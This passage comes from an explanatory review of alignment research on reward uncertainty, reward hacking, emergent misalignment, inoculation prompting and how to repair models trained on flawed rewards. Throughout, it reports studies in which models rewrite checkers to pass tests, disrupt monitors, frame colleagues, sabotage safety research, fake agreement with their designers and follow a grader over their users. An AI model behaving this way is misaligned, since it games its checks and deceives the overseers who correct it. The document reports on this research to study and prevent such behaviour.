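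In simulations, learners that lacked relevant considerations disobeyed too often, while those with irrelevant ones obeyed more and still eventually gained the full benefit of acting independently. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many considerations rather than too few. They also propose that a learner obey its first few orders while checking whether its model can explain them, and keep obeying if it often cannot. With ten trial orders, this improved the results of learners with missing considerations and did not harm the others. Carey replies that a learner that can detect some kinds of error is still incorrigible when it comes to other kinds.

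### Values or errors of judgement

A learner also has to decide which of a person's actions reflect their values and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone cannot settle this. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Any behaviour can be explained as the perfect pursuit of some goal or as a perfectly mistaken pursuit of the opposite goal. Both explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so further observation cannot distinguish them. By contrast, ambiguity caused by limited observation can disappear when evaluators see everything.

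Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of these explanations, as scientists often do, does not identify the true one. The two extreme explanations are about equally simple, and the true one is likely to be more complicated than either because it has to describe a person's particular biases.

The problem would undermine the off-switch game. Suppose the robot thought the person equally likely to be always right or always wrong. Deferring would yield 0.6 if the person were always right and −0.8 if always wrong, an average of −0.1, so the robot would switch itself off instead of deferring.

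One reply is that nobody has to infer values from behaviour alone. Inverse reward design and the off-switch game both assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which is usually reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows such assumptions, but it implies that designers have to supply them and that no amount of observed behaviour will correct a learner given the wrong ones.

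### Discounting uncertain rewards

An ordinary reward model gives no indication of how reliable its score is. Several methods published in 2026 estimate the uncertainty and reduce the score accordingly. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several existing rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

adjusted reward = −T log(average of exp(−r/T)),

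where the average is over the possible rewards r. In RLHF, T is the strength of the KL penalty. When T is very large the formula gives the ordinary average, and when T is close to zero it gives the worst case. On the map with lava, the direct route has an adjusted reward of 12.9 at T = 10, so it beats the detour's 12. At T = 5 its adjusted reward is 10.8, and the learner takes the detour.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested a similar idea on a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal calculations on typical answers, using only answers to questions from GSM8K. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answer when the system picked the highest-scoring of 512 answers.

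| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% as the number of answers to choose from grew, so the penalty prevented most of the over-optimisation. But choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked almost as well. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model favoured a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it.

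*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tests a learner that discounts an action when its own value estimates disagree or when three simulated evaluators disagree. In a small grid world with three traps that had a high proxy reward, this learner made 93.6% fewer visits to the traps than a standard learner. However, Singha had made one evaluator five times noisier at the traps than elsewhere, so the evaluators disagreed more there by design. In a simpler test, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0. The paper gives the remaining gap between observed and true return as 3.2, but the returns it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

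### When the reward model is confidently wrong

Discounting fails if the reward model gives a bad answer a high score and the uncertainty estimate is low. The proxy described earlier scored a good answer 0.52 and a rare, bad one 0.58. With penalties of 0.02 for the good answer and 0.30 for the bad one, the good answer wins, 0.50 to 0.28. If the bad answer's penalty is only 0.05, it still wins, 0.53 to 0.50. On BIG-Bench Hard, Yu and colleagues found the reward model so misleading that combining it with the penalty gave half the accuracy of using the penalty alone.

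Designers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and checking where they disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that models trained on related data can share the errors that optimisation finds, and cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that combining the models does not remove shared errors. If every evaluator preferred flattering answers, all the reward models would probably learn that preference, and their agreement would wrongly suggest low uncertainty.

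Shared errors are also more harmful than random ones. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reversed 20% of the rewards for a small language model's answers and measured how closely the resulting training update followed the one from correct rewards. A score of 1 means the update fully followed the correct direction. Random reversals left the score at 1.01, but reversals that consistently favoured short answers reduced it to 0.29. When the same rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the score fell to −0.13, so the update pushed the model in the wrong direction. Disagreement between evaluators can reveal random errors, which did little damage here, but may miss consistent ones.

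Calibrating a reward model's uncertainty may help only with answers similar to its training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to output a range of likely scores, then use examples it has not seen to adjust the width of the range. This improved its predictions on the answers it was most confident about. But the examples come from the same source as the training data, and the researchers acknowledge that the ranges may be unreliable if optimisation leads the learner to produce answers far from that data. Their detailed results also cover only the reward model's predictions, so they do not establish that a learner trained with it would behave better.

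### Someone still has to notice

A learner that is uncertain about its reward has a reason to wait for a person's decision and then revise its estimate of the true reward, whereas a learner that is certain can gain by avoiding correction. Uncertainty therefore keeps correction possible, which is an advantage over a fixed proxy, but someone still has to recognise the fault and correct it.

If the person in the off-switch game always allows a good action but notices only one bad action in five, deferring yields −0.04, slightly worse than switching off. If the person notices no bad actions, deferring yields −0.2, the same as acting without asking. The evaluators who watched the robot hand would have allowed it to continue, because from their viewpoint it appeared to be grasping the ball.

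If the learner knows how often people miss faults, it can give their approval less weight. But if it overestimates their judgement, it will treat each mistaken approval as evidence that the action was good and become more confident in the error. Uncertainty estimates can help designers decide which answers to inspect closely, but they will not identify the answers about which a reward model is confidently wrong. Designers still need random inspections and an independent measure to find those.

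## Repairing a model already trained on the flawed reward

A corrected reward affects only later training. The habits that the old reward taught remain in the model's parameters, even after deployment, until its designers retrain or replace it.

Retraining with the corrected reward can be slow to remove a habit. Many coding models learn by GRPO, a method that compares a group of attempts at each problem and favours the better ones. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, note that the model stops learning once all the attempts in a group score about the same. Suppose a model cheats so often that only 1% of its attempts are honest and correct, and the new reward gives cheating no credit. A group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing an honest success. In the other 92% of groups, every attempt scores zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

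### Habits that resurface

A model can also have a tendency to cheat that no test of its current behaviour reveals. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle along with the program that checks the answer. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the checker to accept any answer. The researchers first collected about 16,000 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the check, a common way to filter training data. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining solutions had passed by cheating.

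Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the puzzle by reinforcement learning alone, and six never learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned these resistant models on the example solutions before the reinforcement learning. The models almost never cheated at first, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, and some abandoned correct methods they had been using. One model with 8 billion parameters never took up cheating.

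Models that had learned to cheat on the puzzle also cheated on other programming tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar effect. After training on some exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar ones more often, whether or not anyone asked them to. Qwen models did so only when asked.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Learning to cheat on tests can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents that resembled ordinary training text, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be passed by cheating. Rogero reports that learning to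 cheat drastically increased deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Jose and Stastny add that the models co-operated with malicious people and faked agreement with their designers' aims.

The size of the effect varies widely between models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the design at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. The table shows how often four of the trained models misbehaved. In one test, a model could disrupt a system meant to monitor it, and in another, it could falsely accuse a colleague of misconduct for its own benefit.

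| Model | Source of its knowledge of the exploits | Disrupted the monitor | Framed the colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |

The two Olmo 7B runs differed only in their random seed. A larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from instructions, but its other misbehaviour hardly increased. Training Olmo 7B on the same tasks with the exploits disabled also raised misbehaviour slightly, so cheating may not explain all of the misbehaviour measured in that model. Designers therefore cannot assume that a model that has cheated is broadly misaligned, but they should check for other misbehaviour as well as cheating.

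### Going back or training further

The most direct repair is to return to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This removes everything the model has learned since then, including the improvements. It works only if the designers go back far enough. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the version from just before reinforcement learning almost never cheated, but the cheating would return if training resumed with the same loophole. To prevent this, the designers would have to close the loophole, or go back to before the fine-tuning and remove the bad examples.

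Further training keeps the improvements but may remove the fault only in some situations. Anthropic trained its misaligned models with RLHF on chat-like requests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 40% of such tasks might still misbehave in 28%.

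Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad examples shifts a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular features of the examples, such as a code template. Later training on ordinary conversations could then correct the general tendencies without reaching those that appear only in other settings.

They tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code. This training can make a model give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly. They then asked the models such questions, both normally and in a format that resembled the training examples. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

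| Training | Model | Ordinary format | Format resembling training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |

Mixing good examples into the training data hid the problem from the ordinary test without removing it. Training on good examples afterwards worked much better, leaving about one misaligned answer in 250 even in the coding format. This result is more encouraging than Anthropic's, possibly because this model had a simple fault from fine-tuning and was tested on short questions, while Anthropic's had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning and was working as an agent.

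### Telling the model not to cheat

Designers could leave the model as it is and tell it not to cheat. METR tried this in June 2025, and Rogero reproduces its results.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Keep to the approaches that the designer had in mind | 95% |
| Avoid cheating | 80% |
| Avoid reward hacking | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

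None of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. The differences between them may mean little. If each figure came from 20 runs, for instance, a fall from 80% to 70% would reflect a change in only two runs.

Instructions given during training can fail too. In one version of their experiment, Golechha and colleagues described the exploits to the models and explicitly prohibited their use. The models learned to use them anyway, because cheating still earned more reward. Such an instruction may even make matters worse, since the model is then rewarded for disobeying.

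### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

In *inoculation prompting*, designers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, or say that it is acceptable, and leave this instruction out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on programming solutions that worked only for the test case shown. When the training requests asked for such solutions, the model later cheated less on ordinary requests. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it also solved more problems correctly than before the fine-tuning, although every training example was a cheat. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples.

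One proposed reason is that the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, so training has less to change. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time on an ordinary request and 90% of the time when asked to cheat. If its only options are cheating and honesty, training on an example of cheating raises its preference for cheating in proportion to 1 minus the current probability of cheating. That is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.10 with it, so the update is almost ten times smaller with the instruction.

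Wichers and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. Instructions that made the original model misbehave more also tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where the comparison worked. Irrelevant instructions, such as a request to avoid the programming language C#, were much less effective. This suggests that the content of the instruction matters, as well as the difference between training and later use.

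Another explanation is that models are trained on a great deal of text in which people who cheat are also dishonest in other ways, so learning to cheat may lead a model to behave like a generally dishonest character. If cheating is allowed, it no longer implies dishonesty, which would explain why inoculation can prevent other misbehaviour even when the model still learns to cheat.

Jose and Stastny found this pattern when they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems whose tests were wrong, so a model could pass them only by cheating. Without inoculation, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale of other misbehaviour. The inoculated models also learned to cheat, but scored about the same on that scale as models that had never learned to.

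According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and has begun using it to train Claude. But Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their models. Those models had shown less misbehaviour to begin with, so inoculation may have had little to prevent.

Inoculation prevents a fault from spreading during training, so it cannot by itself repair a model that has already learned the fault. Designers would have to return to an earlier version and repeat the training with an instruction that permits the cheating. A less demanding alternative would be to add that instruction to records of past cheating and fine-tune a model on them. Anthropic tried a version of this, and Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment still appeared, especially when the model worked as an agent.

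### Where inoculation fails

Designers can only write an inoculation prompt for a fault they know about. The effect of the wording is also hard to predict. In a test of sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues found that telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Preliminary results in two of their settings suggested that inoculation weakens as training continues. Two of the six models they tested also became more willing to misbehave when asked, which could make them easier to misuse.

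Inoculation can also make the inoculation prompt a trigger for the fault. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, some training examples taught GPT-4.1 to answer as if it were Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the trained models gave Hitler's name as their own 31% of the time. Inoculation with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing nearly eliminated this in ordinary use, but giving the models the same instruction after training brought it back almost 100% of the time. In some runs, an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought it back, so a designer who added that instruction as a precaution could have triggered the fault.

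Conditional misbehaviour was less common under conditions closer to Anthropic's. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to answer trivia questions wrongly, then used the inoculation prompt with unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training examples, but 11.6% when it had written them itself, as happens in reinforcement learning. In a similar test of another model, training on examples that included written reasoning reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. These were small fine-tuning experiments, so they do not show how much conditional misbehaviour remains in models such as Claude.

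In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to inoculate a model before the faulty training began. They invented a word for a setting in which bad behaviour is allowed and trained the model on documents that explained the word. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with the word in its instructions. When they later left the word out, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without this preparation. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better, and the benefit did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model. Instructions similar to those used in training also brought back some of the misbehaviour.

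Jose and Stastny trained their Llama model on about 56,000 invented documents that had no special word and presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in tests. The model came to defend this view, even in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for other misbehaviour, worse than the scores of models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated view of cheating is therefore poor evidence of how cheating will affect it.

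### Whether a model follows the grader or the user

A repair may also change only a model's predictions about its grader, the program that scores its work. Suppose the model has learned to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. If the designers correct the grader, the model will behave well wherever it predicts the grader will check. A model that has learned to do what its user asks would also behave well there, so ordinary tests would not distinguish the two.

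*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If the first copy uses double quotation marks much more often than the second, the model is following the grader, a tendency the researchers call *reward-seeking*.

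Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
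|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The 87% shows that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. A designer who saw only the 9% would probably conclude that this version was honest. The early version depended much less on what it believed the grader wanted, which is a reason to consider going back further than the last version that passes the ordinary tests.

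Training that rewards cheating can strengthen the tendency. For a GPT-OSS model, the average difference in coding style between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after the model learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

Designers could repeat this measurement after a repair. If the GPT-OSS model stopped cheating but the difference stayed near 86 points, the repair would have changed little besides the model's prediction of what earns reward. A fall to about 33 points would suggest that the repair had undone the effect of the cheating, but the model might still seek reward. Højmark and colleagues measured models before and after the models learned to cheat, but did not test a repaired one.

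A small difference is hard to interpret, because the model may not have absorbed the documents or may not recall them during the task. Jose and Stastny's results make this a serious concern, although they also found that documents can shape later behaviour if they teach a new association instead of contradicting an old one. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. But most of their tests were short programming tasks, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of o3. A more capable model might also recognise that someone had altered its beliefs.

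### Evidence that a repair worked

Less cheating on the tasks where designers found the fault is weak evidence that the repair worked, because every fix that left misbehaviour that appears only under certain conditions also passed some ordinary test. Designers should test the repaired model in settings that resemble the faulty training, with the same tools, file layouts and phrases. If they used inoculation, they should also test with the inoculation prompt, similar wording and prompts that say the opposite. The tests should include long agentic tasks, since Anthropic's chat tests missed most of the remaining misbehaviour.

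These tests have to be large enough to find rare faults. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of answers, designers need to check about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. They also need to compare the model with one that had similar training without the loophole, because ordinary training can change the scores too.

A harder test is to resume training a copy of the repaired model with a loophole available and measure how soon it cheats. Khalifa and colleagues' models that had seen examples of cheating looked almost identical to those that hadn't until reinforcement learning began. If the repaired copy starts cheating no sooner than a model that never learned to cheat, the repair has probably removed the tendency, but if it starts much sooner, the tendency was still there. The designers should test several copies, because results vary between runs, and discard the copies afterwards.

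Designers should also use an independent measure to check that the model solves tasks honestly. A model that has stopped cheating but lost the skill that cheating replaced is only partly repaired. Even a model that passes all these tests needs monitoring in use, because nobody can list every phrase or setting that might bring a fault back.
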